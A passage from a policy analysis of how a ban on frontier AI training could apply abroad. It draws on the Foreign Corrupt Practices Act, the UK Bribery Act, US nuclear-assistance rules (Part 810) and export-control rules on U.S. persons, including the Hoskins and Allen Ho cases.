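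| Hawley bill | US persons and companies they control | AI research and development of any size | Covered in China, and elsewhere if done for or with a Chinese entity |
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Member states | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Nationals covered only on a wide reading of "jurisdiction" |
| UK cyber clause | AI companies anywhere that supply important British services | Inspection and testing, with no training ban | Covered through use in Britain |
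| EU AI Act, Article 2 (in force) | Mainly providers on the EU market, wherever based | Safety and transparency duties, with no training ban | Covered once the model reaches the EU |

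## The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

Most of the AI proposals leave unclear how a ban would apply to a laboratory's foreign subsidiaries and staff. Congress faced the same problem in the 1970s over bribery. After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, that they had made questionable or illegal payments, many to foreign officials. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business. For the next twenty years, the United States was almost alone in prosecuting its own companies for this.

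### Who the Act covers

The Act covers three classes of defendant:

- Issuers: companies that have securities registered in the United States or must file reports with the SEC. Many are foreign companies whose shares trade in New York.
- Domestic concerns: in the words of the U.S. Code, "any individual who is a citizen, national, or resident of the United States", and most businesses that are organised under American law or have their principal place of business in the country.
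- Anyone else who acts to further a bribe "while in the territory of the United States". Congress added this class in 1998, in the U.S. Code's section on *Prohibited foreign trade practices by persons other than issuers or domestic concerns*.

The Act also covers the officers, directors, employees and agents of an issuer or a domestic concern, whatever their nationality, and shareholders who act on its behalf.

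Under the 1977 text, prosecutors also had to show that the defendant had used the mails or some "instrumentality of interstate commerce" to further the bribe. A phone call or bank transfer between the United States and another country was enough. But an American in Jakarta who paid a minister in cash from a local account, and never contacted anyone at home, could escape liability. In 1998 Congress closed that gap with a clause headed "Alternative jurisdiction". It forbids a "United States person" from taking any corrupt step towards a bribe "outside the United States", whether or not the person uses the mails or interstate commerce.

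The dolphin statute in *Mitchell* lacked a clause like this, and a legislature could copy the clause into a training ban almost word for word. The clause defines a United States person as an American national or a business organised under American law. A German engineer who lives in San Francisco is a domestic concern but not a United States person, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the phone call or bank transfer. A ban that borrowed this narrower definition would not cover the many foreign nationals at American laboratories once they were working abroad.

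An individual who wilfully breaks the domestic-concern provisions faces up to five years in prison and a fine of $100,000, and the employer may not pay the fine. The prison term would suit a training ban because it is well above the one-year minimum in most extradition treaties, which Hawley's bill does not meet. The rule on fines would also suit a ban because it would stop a laboratory from promising to cover its engineers' fines.

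One of the FCPA's defences, however, would defeat a training ban. A defendant is not liable if the payment was lawful under the "written laws and regulations" of the official's country. This rarely hinders prosecutors, because hardly any country has a written law that lets its officials take bribes. But a non-member state's law might well permit frontier training, and its government might have licensed the run being prosecuted. A legislature that copied the FCPA would have to leave the defence out, and would then face the kind of open conflict with host states that bribery prosecutors mostly avoid.

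Suspects abroad are also easier to catch when countries agree that bribery is a crime. In October 2026 Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty in Oklahoma to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials, more than thirteen years after the US Department of Justice announced the charges. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), Interpol and Panama's border service had found and arrested Jensen in May, and by September Jensen was in American custody. Panama would have had much less reason to help if the charge had been training a model that Panamanian law allowed.

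### Foreign subsidiaries

A subsidiary organised and based abroad is not a domestic concern, even if an American company owns all of it. Congress left such subsidiaries out on purpose. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Hoskins* (2018) quotes the 1977 conference report on the "inherent jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of binding them directly.

The drafters instead regulated the companies and people connected to the subsidiary. An American company is liable if it bribes "indirectly through any other person or entity". American citizens and residents who work for the subsidiary are liable as individuals, because the drafters expected that covering them would cause fewer diplomatic difficulties. If an American laboratory's Irish subsidiary carried out a forbidden training run, a ban modelled on the Act would cover the American engineers in Dublin and any executive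 in California who had paid for the run. It would not cover the Irish company or, in most cases, its Irish staff. Hawley's bill would bind the Irish company as well.

Prosecutors can charge the parent if it took part, for example if it "authorized, directed, or controlled" what the subsidiary did, in the words of the enforcement agencies' guide (quoted in Mondaq's *Second Edition of the DOJ/SEC FCPA Resource Guide*). A parent that pays through an intermediary cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because the Act treats people as knowing a fact if they are "aware of a high probability" that it is true and do not actually believe otherwise. A similar rule would help against a laboratory that sent money and code to an affiliate in a non-member state and deliberately avoided learning how large the next training run would be.

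The guide also relies on agency, in which one party acts for another and under its control. If a subsidiary is its parent's agent, the parent is liable for what the subsidiary does. According to Mondaq, the guide's first edition treated a subsidiary as an agent for all purposes, so a parent could be liable for bribes it neither knew about nor approved. A senior Justice Department official seemed to back away from that position in 2019. Defence lawyers have long objected to the broad theory, with some reason. Almost every parent has the power to control its subsidiaries, so the theory could make the Act's omission of subsidiaries pointless.

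Issuers must also keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. This duty extends to the subsidiaries in an issuer's consolidated accounts, but where the issuer holds half the votes or fewer, the issuer need only use its influence in good faith to secure compliance. If an Indian subsidiary records a bribe as a "marketing expense", the parent can therefore be in breach even if nobody at headquarters knew of it. The SEC can enforce these provisions without finding a bribe. *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance* (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026) describes a January 2026 settlement in which the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland paid $40 million under them for inflating a business segment's results.

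A training ban could likewise require a parent company to keep an accurate record of the computation that every company in its group used. Prosecutors could then act on a false record without proving who had ordered the training run. The FCPA's accounting rules apply only to issuers, so a training ban would have to extend this duty to privately held laboratories.

### The executive who stayed in Paris

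Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, worked in Paris for Alstom, a French power and transport company. Alstom's American subsidiary in Connecticut wanted a $118 million contract to build a coal-fired power plant in Indonesia, and it hired two consultants to bribe the officials in charge. Prosecutors alleged that Hoskins helped choose the consultants and authorise their payments. He emailed and telephoned colleagues in the United States about the scheme, but he did not travel there while it was going on and never worked for the American subsidiary.

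On those facts Hoskins did not obviously belong to any class the Act covers, so the government charged him with conspiring with and aiding people who did. Courts usually allow this. In 1833 the Supreme Court accepted that an outsider could be guilty of helping a postmaster steal a letter, although the offence applied only to postal employees.

The Second Circuit rejected the theory in 2018 because it found that Congress had deliberately left people in Hoskins's position unpunished. An early Senate draft had relied on conspiracy and complicity to cover individuals. The Carter administration, worried about fairness to foreigners among other things, asked for more precision, and Congress instead listed who could be liable. The list, as amended, covers nearly every combination of nationality, place and connection to an American company. The one obvious omission is a foreigner who acts abroad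 and is neither an agent of an American company nor has a role in one. The court added that the presumption against extraterritoriality would have led to the same result, because a conspiracy charge applies abroad only as far as the underlying offence does.

The government's remaining argument, which it made at trial in 2019, was that Hoskins had been an agent of the American subsidiary. The jury convicted him of seven FCPA counts and four of money laundering. The trial judge threw out the FCPA convictions for lack of evidence, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022).

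The majority did not find that the American subsidiary controlled Hoskins. Its executives had given him instructions about the consultants, and he had asked for the "all clear" before offering one consultant better terms. But they had not hired him, could not dismiss him, and had no say in his pay, and he could not sign contracts on the subsidiary's behalf. In the majority's view, he had supported a sister company because that was his department's job. Judge Raymond Lohier dissented, taking a broader view of agency. JD Supra's *Second Circuit Affirms FCPA Acquittal* summarizes his concern as a risk of "gamesmanship".

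That concern applies with some force to AI. Suppose an American laboratory moved its training team to an affiliate in a non-member state, with foreign managers who set pay and hired staff. Researchers in California could send the foreign engineers detailed technical requests every day, and on the majority's reasoning those engineers might still not be agents of the American company. Large companies often organise their staff this way for ordinary reasons, so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that the structure was a sham.

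Hoskins's money-laundering convictions, for which the judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, stood because the bribe money had gone from Connecticut to Maryland and on to Indonesia. Courts elsewhere in the United States do not have to follow the Second Circuit, and in 2019 a federal judge in Chicago declined to do so in a case against the Ukrainian businessman Dmitry Firtash. Still, a legislature that wanted to punish foreigners who help its nationals break a training ban would be wise to cover them explicitly in the statute. The host state would then have a stronger objection, because the home state could no longer rely on their nationality.

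### Failing to prevent a bribe

Much of the argument about control does not arise under British law. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person "associated with" it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for the company. Anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company can be an associated person, including an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone at the company knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Otherwise, it faces an unlimited fine.

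The offence covers companies incorporated in the United Kingdom and any foreign company that carries on part of its business there, wherever the bribery happens. The person who pays the bribe need not have any tie to Britain, because the test is whether the payment would have been an offence if the usual requirement of a British connection did not exist. The Act can therefore make a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf by a foreign subsidiary or contractor that British law does not regulate directly.

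Petrofac, an energy-services company incorporated in Jersey, outside the United Kingdom, pleaded guilty in 2021 to seven counts of failing to prevent bribery in Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and had to pay £77 million. Individuals are harder to convict because prosecutors must prove what each one did. Prickett (2026) reports in *Former Petrofac executives in court for bribing UAE officials* that two former senior executives of the company have only just gone on trial in London, accused of paying $23 million in bribes for contracts worth $3.4 billion in the Emirates.

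An offence of failing to prevent unlicensed training would work well against the relocated laboratory in the Hoskins example. Prosecutors would have to prove that the foreign engineers were performing services for the American company, but not that the company controlled them. To defend itself, the company would have to show that it had taken serious steps to stop them, such as tracking its chips and restricting access to its code.

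The British model also has a gap, because the associated person must intend to benefit the company on trial. Government guidance accepts that a parent is not automatically liable for a bribe that wins business only for its subsidiary. Under a training ban with the same rule, a parent might escape liability for a model that its foreign affiliate trained and sold on its own account, even if the profits eventually reached the parent. A ban could drop the requirement of intent to benefit the parent, since whether the model exists would matter much more than who earns money from it.

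### Twenty years alone

After 1977, American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that more than 30 per cent of the surveyed companies with foreign business believed the Act had cost them some of that business. Other governments showed little interest in copying the law. Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until the late 1990s.

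A survey of companies that dislike a law is weak evidence. *Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines, offers stronger evidence by comparing American business activity after 1977 in countries where bribery was more and less common. Using several measures, including investment and aircraft exports, Hines found unusual declines in the more corrupt countries. He concluded that the Act had weakened American companies' competitive position without doing much to reduce the importance of bribery in international business. Prosecutions were rare in those years, so the companies seem to have responded to the prohibition itself.

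Congress softened and clarified parts of the Act in 1988. The same law urged the president to negotiate an anti-bribery agreement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. The provision, reprinted in the U.S. Code, also required the president to report on what to do if the talks failed to remove the "competitive disadvantage" of American business. The United States and 32 other countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention on 17 December 1997, and Congress amended the FCPA to carry it out in 1998. A Senate committee quoted in the 2018 Hoskins decision still described American companies as being at a disadvantage to competitors who bribed "without fear of penalty".

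The convention dealt with the complaint by requiring every party to make foreign bribery a crime, as it already was for American companies. Each party must cover offences committed even partly on its territory, but its duty to cover its nationals abroad is weaker. Article 4 requires a party to cover bribery by its nationals abroad only if its law already lets it prosecute them for other offences abroad, and on the same principles. Britain did not extend its bribery law to nationals abroad until 2001. A training treaty that copied this article would let countries that traditionally prosecute only crimes committed on their own territory leave out engineers who emigrate, so it would be better to require every party to cover its nationals abroad.

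The convention is firmer on extradition. It treats dual criminality as met for any offence it covers, and a party that refuses to surrender someone only because they are its national must pass the case to its own prosecutors. Neither rule binds states outside the convention, and China and India were not signatories.

This history is encouraging for a training ban because a national law grew into a treaty, as Hausenloy and colleagues expect their moratorium to do. Unfortunately, that took twenty years. American companies could survive two decades of lost contracts, but if Scher and colleagues are right about how soon a Chinese company would catch up, a unilateral training ban might lose its purpose within its first year.

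### Whether enforcement spreads

Signing the convention did not guarantee that governments would prosecute. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into alleged bribes by the arms company BAE Systems after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating on counterterrorism. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. American prosecutors pursued BAE instead, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty in Washington to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its efforts to comply with anti-bribery law. It paid $400 million. Parliament passed the Bribery Act the same year, after years of criticism from the OECD.

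In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), the political scientists Kaczmarek and Newman tested whether American prosecutions have this kind of influence more generally. Among countries that had signed the convention, those that had experienced an American case were about twenty times more likely to begin enforcing their own foreign-bribery laws than those that had not. Kaczmarek and Newman argue that a foreign prosecution changes politics at home, because companies facing American fines anyway would often prefer to deal with their own authorities, and governments dislike having a foreign power police their industry.

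Some of this twentyfold effect may have another cause. American prosecutors are more likely to bring a case where local investigators already share evidence, and those are the countries closest to enforcing the law themselves. Even if the whole effect is real, it applies to countries that had already promised to act and had a law to use. It suggests that one determined member state could push other members into enforcing a training ban, but it gives little reason to expect that a non-member would respond the same way, since it would have no such law and might hope to attract the laboratories.

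Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2022), in *Policeman for the World*, studied the steep rise in American enforcement in the mid-2000s, when prosecutors also began to pursue many more foreign companies. They found that companies covered by the Act reduced their investment in countries with a high risk of corruption, compared with companies it did not cover. The threat of prosecution therefore changes what companies do abroad, including some that are not American. But competitors outside the Act can take over the projects that covered companies leave, so total bribery may not fall. Similarly, laboratories from member states might obey the ban on unlicensed AI training while a company from a non-member state hires their former engineers.

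### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump stopped new FCPA investigations and prosecutions for 180 days by executive order, without any change to the Act by Congress. The attorney general could make exceptions. In the order, Trump called enforcement "overexpansive and unpredictable" and argued, as Segall and colleagues report, that it "actively harms American economic competitiveness". Companies had made much the same complaint before 1998, although by 2025 their main competitors' countries had similar laws.

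Article 5 of the OECD convention bars "considerations of national economic interest" from influencing the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery. The order is hard to reconcile with that article, but the convention has no court that could overrule the order. The OECD's monitoring relies on reports and visits by other members, and American judges cannot order the Justice Department to bring a case.

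The department lifted the pause after four months. In guidelines of 9 June 2025, it told prosecutors to limit burdens on American companies abroad and to concentrate on serious misconduct by individuals, bribery linked to drug cartels, threats to national security, and bribes that denied American companies a fair chance to compete. Prosecutors had meanwhile dropped some cases just before trial, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). The SEC announced no FCPA settlements in 2025.

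Enforcement has since continued at a lower level. In December 2025 a judge sentenced Carl Zaglin, the former head of an American uniform company, to eight years in prison for bribing Honduran officials. In July 2026 Scoular, an agricultural company, agreed to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. In November the department brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law that punishes foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). But Miller Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes the pace as slow, and Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) notes that the department has also been trying to end some prominent prosecutions that began under the previous administration.

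The new priorities may also raise suspicions about how prosecutors choose whom to charge. In October 2025 prosecutors indicted the voting-machine company Smartmatic over alleged bribes in the Philippines. Segall and colleagues believe this was the first FCPA indictment of a company in about 15 years. Trump's allies had falsely accused Smartmatic of rigging the 2020 election, and the company has asked the court to dismiss the case as vindictive and selective. Whether or not the claim has merit, a foreign government could raise the same suspicion about a training ban if enforcers pursued some laboratories and not others.

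Other countries can partly make up for reduced American enforcement. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, and Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe intends to uphold anti-corruption norms without the United States. These countries can act because they passed their own foreign bribery laws under the convention. If the FCPA had still been the only such law in 2025, the pause would have suspended nearly all criminal enforcement against foreign bribery.

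A gap in enforcement would do more damage under a training ban than under the FCPA. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring an FCPA charge, so a company that paid bribes during the pause could still face trial under the next president. A laboratory could finish a large training run in four months. A later government could prosecute the people responsible, but they would already have the model.

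## The US licensing rule for nuclear work abroad

American nuclear law often punishes Americans for something their host state allows, which the FCPA rarely does. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful for any person to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Because an ordinary power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, the section covers help with civil power stations as well as with bomb materials.

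A legislature could draft most of a ban by replacing "special nuclear material" with "frontier training" in this statute. Its prohibition includes the words "outside of the United States", so the presumption against extraterritoriality is no obstacle. The Department of Energy's Part 810 regulations apply to "all persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and almost the same phrase was not enough to cover foreign conduct in *Mitchell*. But here the statute itself covers foreign conduct, and the regulations only identify who is bound.

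The rule also uses broad verbs. Until 2004 the section covered only people who engaged in production. Congress then added those who "participate in the development" of the material, and the department's definition of development includes design research and the testing of prototypes. An AI ban with these verbs would cover an engineer who designed a training run in a non-member state and flew home before it started, whereas a ban that mentioned only "training" might not.

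### Who needs permission, and for what

American citizens, foreign nationals and American companies' subsidiaries abroad may all need permission, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), which set out the current version of Part 810. The rule applies only to those under US jurisdiction, so it does not cover a Chinese engineer who works in China for a Chinese company and has no connection with the United States.

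An American company is responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees to the extent that it controls their activities. The rule does not define control or set a percentage of shares that establishes it. A similar rule for AI training would help a ban reach a relocated laboratory like the one in the *Hoskins* example, because responsibility would depend on who controlled the work, and daily technical instructions from California would count for more than they did under the FCPA.

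"Assistance" includes instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting services, so an engineer can break the law by answering questions in a meeting, even without carrying documents or equipment. The rule also covers technical data such as blueprints, algorithms and computer code, and the Secretary of Energy may add other forms of assistance.

If an American employer shares controlled nuclear technology with a foreign employee, the law generally treats this as an export, even if it happens in the United States, unless the employee is a permanent resident or a refugee. An employer who needs specific permission must supply the employee's work history and a signed promise not to disclose the technology without the Energy Department's approval. A training ban could require a similar promise from foreign nationals at AI laboratories. The promise would be hard to enforce, but it would at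 least warn them of the restriction before they went home.

Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. The same exemption would leave a larger gap in a training ban, because published papers and open code contain much of what an AI engineer needs. But a ban without the exemption would restrict ordinary science, as Hawley's bill would, and would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

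### Two kinds of authorisation

Most American nuclear work abroad does not need an application. The Secretary of Energy has given a general authorisation for work with listed countries, having decided in advance that such work would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The 2015 list had nearly 50 destinations, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, India or Russia. An engineer or company normally needs a specific authorisation to work with an unlisted country. Work on the most sensitive technologies, such as uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, needs one for every country.

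Before 2015 the department listed the restricted countries instead of the approved ones. A list of approved countries would suit a training ban better, because a country that decided to attract AI laboratories would be restricted by default, without the home state having to notice it first.

The Secretary needs the State Department's agreement to grant a specific authorisation, and must consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization*, the official online text of the regulation, lists the factors they weigh, including whether the country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all its peaceful nuclear material. The government also considers how much the help would add to the country's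 existing capabilities and whether another supplier could provide it.

A state that had agreed to a single licensed developer would have little use for this case-by-case weighing, because it would refuse nearly every application. It could instead use another part of the scheme. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* gives full-time employees of the IAEA a general authorisation for their work there. A training ban could authorise the international developer's employees in the same way, wherever its data centres were.

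### Reports and penalties

Even people with a general authorisation must report to the department within 30 days of starting work. They must name the recipient, describe the work and confirm that the recipient has agreed not to pass the technology on to a restricted destination without the department's approval. Employees need not report if their employer does. A report 30 days into a training run that might last four months would come rather late. The 2015 rule's special provision for Ukraine is a better model because it required a report at least ten days before work began.

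A person who wilfully breaks section 57b faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation. The criminal fines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2024) are small by comparison, at $10,000 and $20,000.

For decades the Department of Energy could not fine companies, so a careless exporter faced either a criminal case or little more than a warning. Congress authorised civil penalties in 2018, and the Secretary signed the procedures for them in December 2022, according to the department's *Part 810 Conference* page. The department does not have to prove that a violation was wilful to impose a civil penalty. It encourages companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovery, which may reduce the penalty.

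The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised the maximum civil penalty to $127,973 per violation. That maximum probably still applies, because the government issued no inflation multiplier for 2026, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) explained when it left its own fines unchanged. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so under the same formula an illegal training run of 120 days would draw a fine of at most about $15 million. A large laboratory could treat that as a minor addition to its computing bill. A training ban would need a penalty based on the cost of the run or the company's turnover.

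### The Allen Ho case

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen, lived in Delaware and China. He was a senior adviser to China General Nuclear, China's largest nuclear power company, which the state owned. He also owned Energy Technology International, a small consulting firm based at his Delaware home. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016), Ho used the firm to recruit American experts who could save the Chinese company years of research.

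The indictment describes six of them. One was a senior manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government. Most of the others worked, or had worked, for a nuclear company in Pennsylvania. They advised on fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core and computer codes that model how a reactor behaves. This was civilian engineering for power stations, and the Chinese government wanted it. The indictment does not allege that anyone passed on classified information or helped to build a weapon.

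The grand jury indicted Ho, the consulting firm and China General Nuclear in April 2016. One count alleged a conspiracy to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. It also alleged an intent to secure an advantage for China, which made life imprisonment possible. The other count charged Ho alone with conspiring to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general.

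Ho pleaded guilty to the nuclear conspiracy in January 2017. On 31 August a judge in Knoxville sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee (2017). CNN (2017) described prosecutions of this kind as rare.

The prosecutors' evidence was unusually good because the scheme ran through the United States. Ho emailed American experts there, signed contracts with them through a Delaware company and paid them from Delaware. The indictment describes a cheque for $15,555.20 sent from Delaware to Chattanooga and drawn on what Ho called the company's "slush fund". The experts flew to China, gave presentations and came back. One sent a trip report listing further tasks, then emailed the results under the subject lines "Task 4" and "Task 5".

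The emails also helped prove that the conduct was wilful, which is often difficult with a technical regulation. In December 2009 Ho asked one engineer to find experienced fuel designers but "not openly announce this news", to avoid alerting the Pennsylvania company. The next day another recruit wrote that they needed to check for legal problems in transferring nuclear technology to China. The government could establish from its own files that nobody had obtained an authorisation.

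Section 57b also made the case easier to prove because it covers indirect participation. Prosecutors did not have to show that Ho had designed a reactor, or that any particular gram of plutonium came from the advice. A training ban that punished indirect participation would have the same advantage. But an American who had emigrated, worked on site for a local employer and been paid locally would leave little evidence in the United States. The law would probably cover that person too, though the Ho case did not test this.

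China General Nuclear does not appear to have stood trial. Ho's guilty plea gave American prosecutors no power over a state company in Shenzhen, and China had no reason to help them. The US government instead restricted the company's access to technology. In October 2018 the Energy Department adopted a presumption against new authorisations for transfers to the company, and in August 2019 the Commerce Department added it to a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The company continued to build reactors. If a member state charged a foreign AI company with hiring its engineers, it could expect much the same result. It might convict the recruiter it had in custody, but the company would keep what it had learned.

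### What AI has in place of uranium

Nuclear law is built around a material that is scarce, physical and hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which governments can also count and track. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, already restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computation to companies from China and certain other countries.

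The parallel with AI training is only partial. Enriched uranium has few uses, but the same chips can train a frontier model, serve a chatbot or recommend films, and the November rule had to exempt commercial recommender systems. The natural share of uranium-235 is fixed, whereas legislators would have to keep lowering a FLOP threshold as algorithms improved. A finished model is also much easier to copy and move than plutonium.

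Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry more closely in having a small circle of experts, at least for now. Ho met the Tennessee manager through a professional association and looked for recruits among one company's current and retired staff. Only a few companies have carried out the largest training runs, so a government could identify most of the people who have led one and brief them on the law. The circle is much wider below that level, because universities around the world teach machine learning and engineers can learn a good deal on runs too small to need a licence. A ban would therefore work better against the departure of a senior team than against a state that was training its own people.

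The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material and check that governments have not diverted it, so an American official can approve work in another country without having to police the site afterwards. No international body does this for data centres. The MIRI treaty would create one, but its inspectors would have no right to enter non-member states, where they would be needed most. The lack of inspectors would matter less in prosecuting individuals, since the indictment of Ho did not rely on an inspector's finding.

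### Slow licences and foreign competitors

American nuclear companies have complained for years that specific authorisations take too long and that they lose customers while waiting. They repeated this complaint during the revision of Part 810, which took more than three years from proposal to final rule. By then, suppliers from France, Russia, South Korea, Japan and Canada were competing for the same contracts. The industry's main trade association submitted 80 pages of comments on the classification of countries alone.

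The Department of Energy accepted much of the complaint about delays. It promised electronic applications, a study of their causes, and quicker ways of obtaining the assurances it requires from foreign governments. It did not accept that competition should decide who needed a licence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the department must promote peaceful nuclear energy but treat national security as paramount, and the general authorisations already let companies skip a review where the risk is low.

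Since 2024, policy has moved in the industry's favour. Congress ordered the Energy Department that year to review its list of approved countries at least every five years, and to consider grounds other than a cooperation agreement for listing a country. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the department to decide on export requests within 30 days of a complete application, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. In the same order, he told the State Department to pursue 20 new cooperation agreements by January 2029, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The deadline can speed up approvals only to a limited extent, because the 30 days do not begin until the application is complete, and the statute still requires the State Department's consent.

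The department also added Singapore and the Philippines to the list in September 2025 and Thailand in May 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported. Thailand had been off the list since 2015 because its cooperation agreement had expired.

Some specialists who favour nuclear exports doubt the new direction. Lovering (2026), in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, describes the traditional policy as a bargain in which the United States offered superior reactors and demanded strict security and international safeguards in return. The United States exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries. Lovering argues that the Trump administration has changed the purpose of the exports without paying for what the new mission needs, and points to a July 2026 agreement that lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium.

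A state with a training ban could offer a similar bargain, giving other governments access to the licensed developer's models if they adopted the ban. Like the nuclear bargain, this would depend on the state having something that other governments could not easily get elsewhere.

Losing business to foreign suppliers would be more serious in AI than in nuclear work. If a French company wins a reactor contract because the American licence was late, the United States loses money. But France belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common export guidelines, and the new reactor will normally be under IAEA safeguards. If a laboratory in a non-member state takes over a training run that Americans may not join, nobody else's rules apply to it.

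## US export and investment rules on AI work abroad

Two sets of US regulations already bind American citizens and companies abroad in the chip and AI industries. Commerce Department rules limit the help Americans may give to certain foreign weapons, intelligence and chipmaking projects. Treasury Department rules restrict investment in Chinese technology companies and hold American parent companies responsible for deals by their foreign subsidiaries. Neither set bans AI training, but together they contain versions of many of the clauses a ban would need, including a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the Treasury rules.

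### Help without an American product

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information. A control on American products alone could miss an American who repairs a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory with Japanese parts, because that person may export nothing from the United States. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers this gap by regulating the person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule.

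The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (2026) requires U.S. persons to have a licence to "support" foreign nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, certain chemical plants, or the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes moving goods between two foreign countries, even goods that American export law does not otherwise cover. It also includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a project or intelligence service, with examples including servicing equipment, financing and negotiation.

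The weapons prohibitions date from the 1990s. BIS defined "support" in March 2021, according to BCLP's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*. A training ban with the same definition would cover an engineer who joined a foreign laboratory, a consultant who cleaned its data and a banker who arranged its loan, provided each knew what the work was for.

Congress expressly authorised all this in section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control the activities of U.S. persons wherever they are, as Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains. The presumption against extraterritoriality is therefore no obstacle. But the authority covers only listed subjects, mainly weapons and foreign military, security and intelligence services.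 Frontier training is not listed, so Congress would have to add it before BIS could put a general training ban in section 744.6. The fisheries agency in *Mitchell* likewise could not extend the dolphin moratorium by itself.

The definition of a U.S. person includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees, companies organised under American law and anyone physically in the United States. A German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is covered when advising a colleague in Shanghai, but not after moving back to Munich.

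The definition of a U.S. person includes an American company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A laboratory's Singapore subsidiary could therefore send Singaporean engineers to do work that the parent's staff could not, as long as they used nothing subject to American export law and no U.S. person took part. An American manager who arranged the job would still need a licence.

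BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. This requirement covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary because of its parent, whereas section 744.6 does not cover an American company's Singapore subsidiary. The difference can be defended because the licence requirement controls who may receive American technology, while extending section 744.6 to the American company's subsidiary would mean giving orders to a Singaporean company about its own staff.

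### Five days in October 2022

Section 744.6 lets BIS "inform" U.S. persons that an activity might involve forbidden support and therefore needs a licence. BIS had mostly used such notices for particular companies. In its most ambitious use of the section, on 7 October 2022, it informed every U.S. person through the Federal Register that helping Chinese plants make advanced chips could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. This restriction was part of a large package of controls on chips for China and took effect on 12 October.

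Companies acted before they knew exactly what the rule covered. KLA and Lam Research, American makers of chipmaking equipment, withdrew engineers stationed at the memory-chip company Yangtze Memory in Wuhan. The Dutch company ASML told its US employees, including foreigners living in the United States, to stop serving any customer in China until it knew which plants were affected. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop development work.

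The legal argument for the rule was weak. Advanced chips can run the simulations that weapons designers need, but most chips from the affected plants would go into phones and other ordinary products. A defendant could have argued that BIS had used a power over weapons to restrict a whole industry. Companies had little reason to risk prosecution to make that argument, and they complied. A government could not count on the same compliance with a training ban, because an AI laboratory told to stop its main activity would have far more to gain from going to court.

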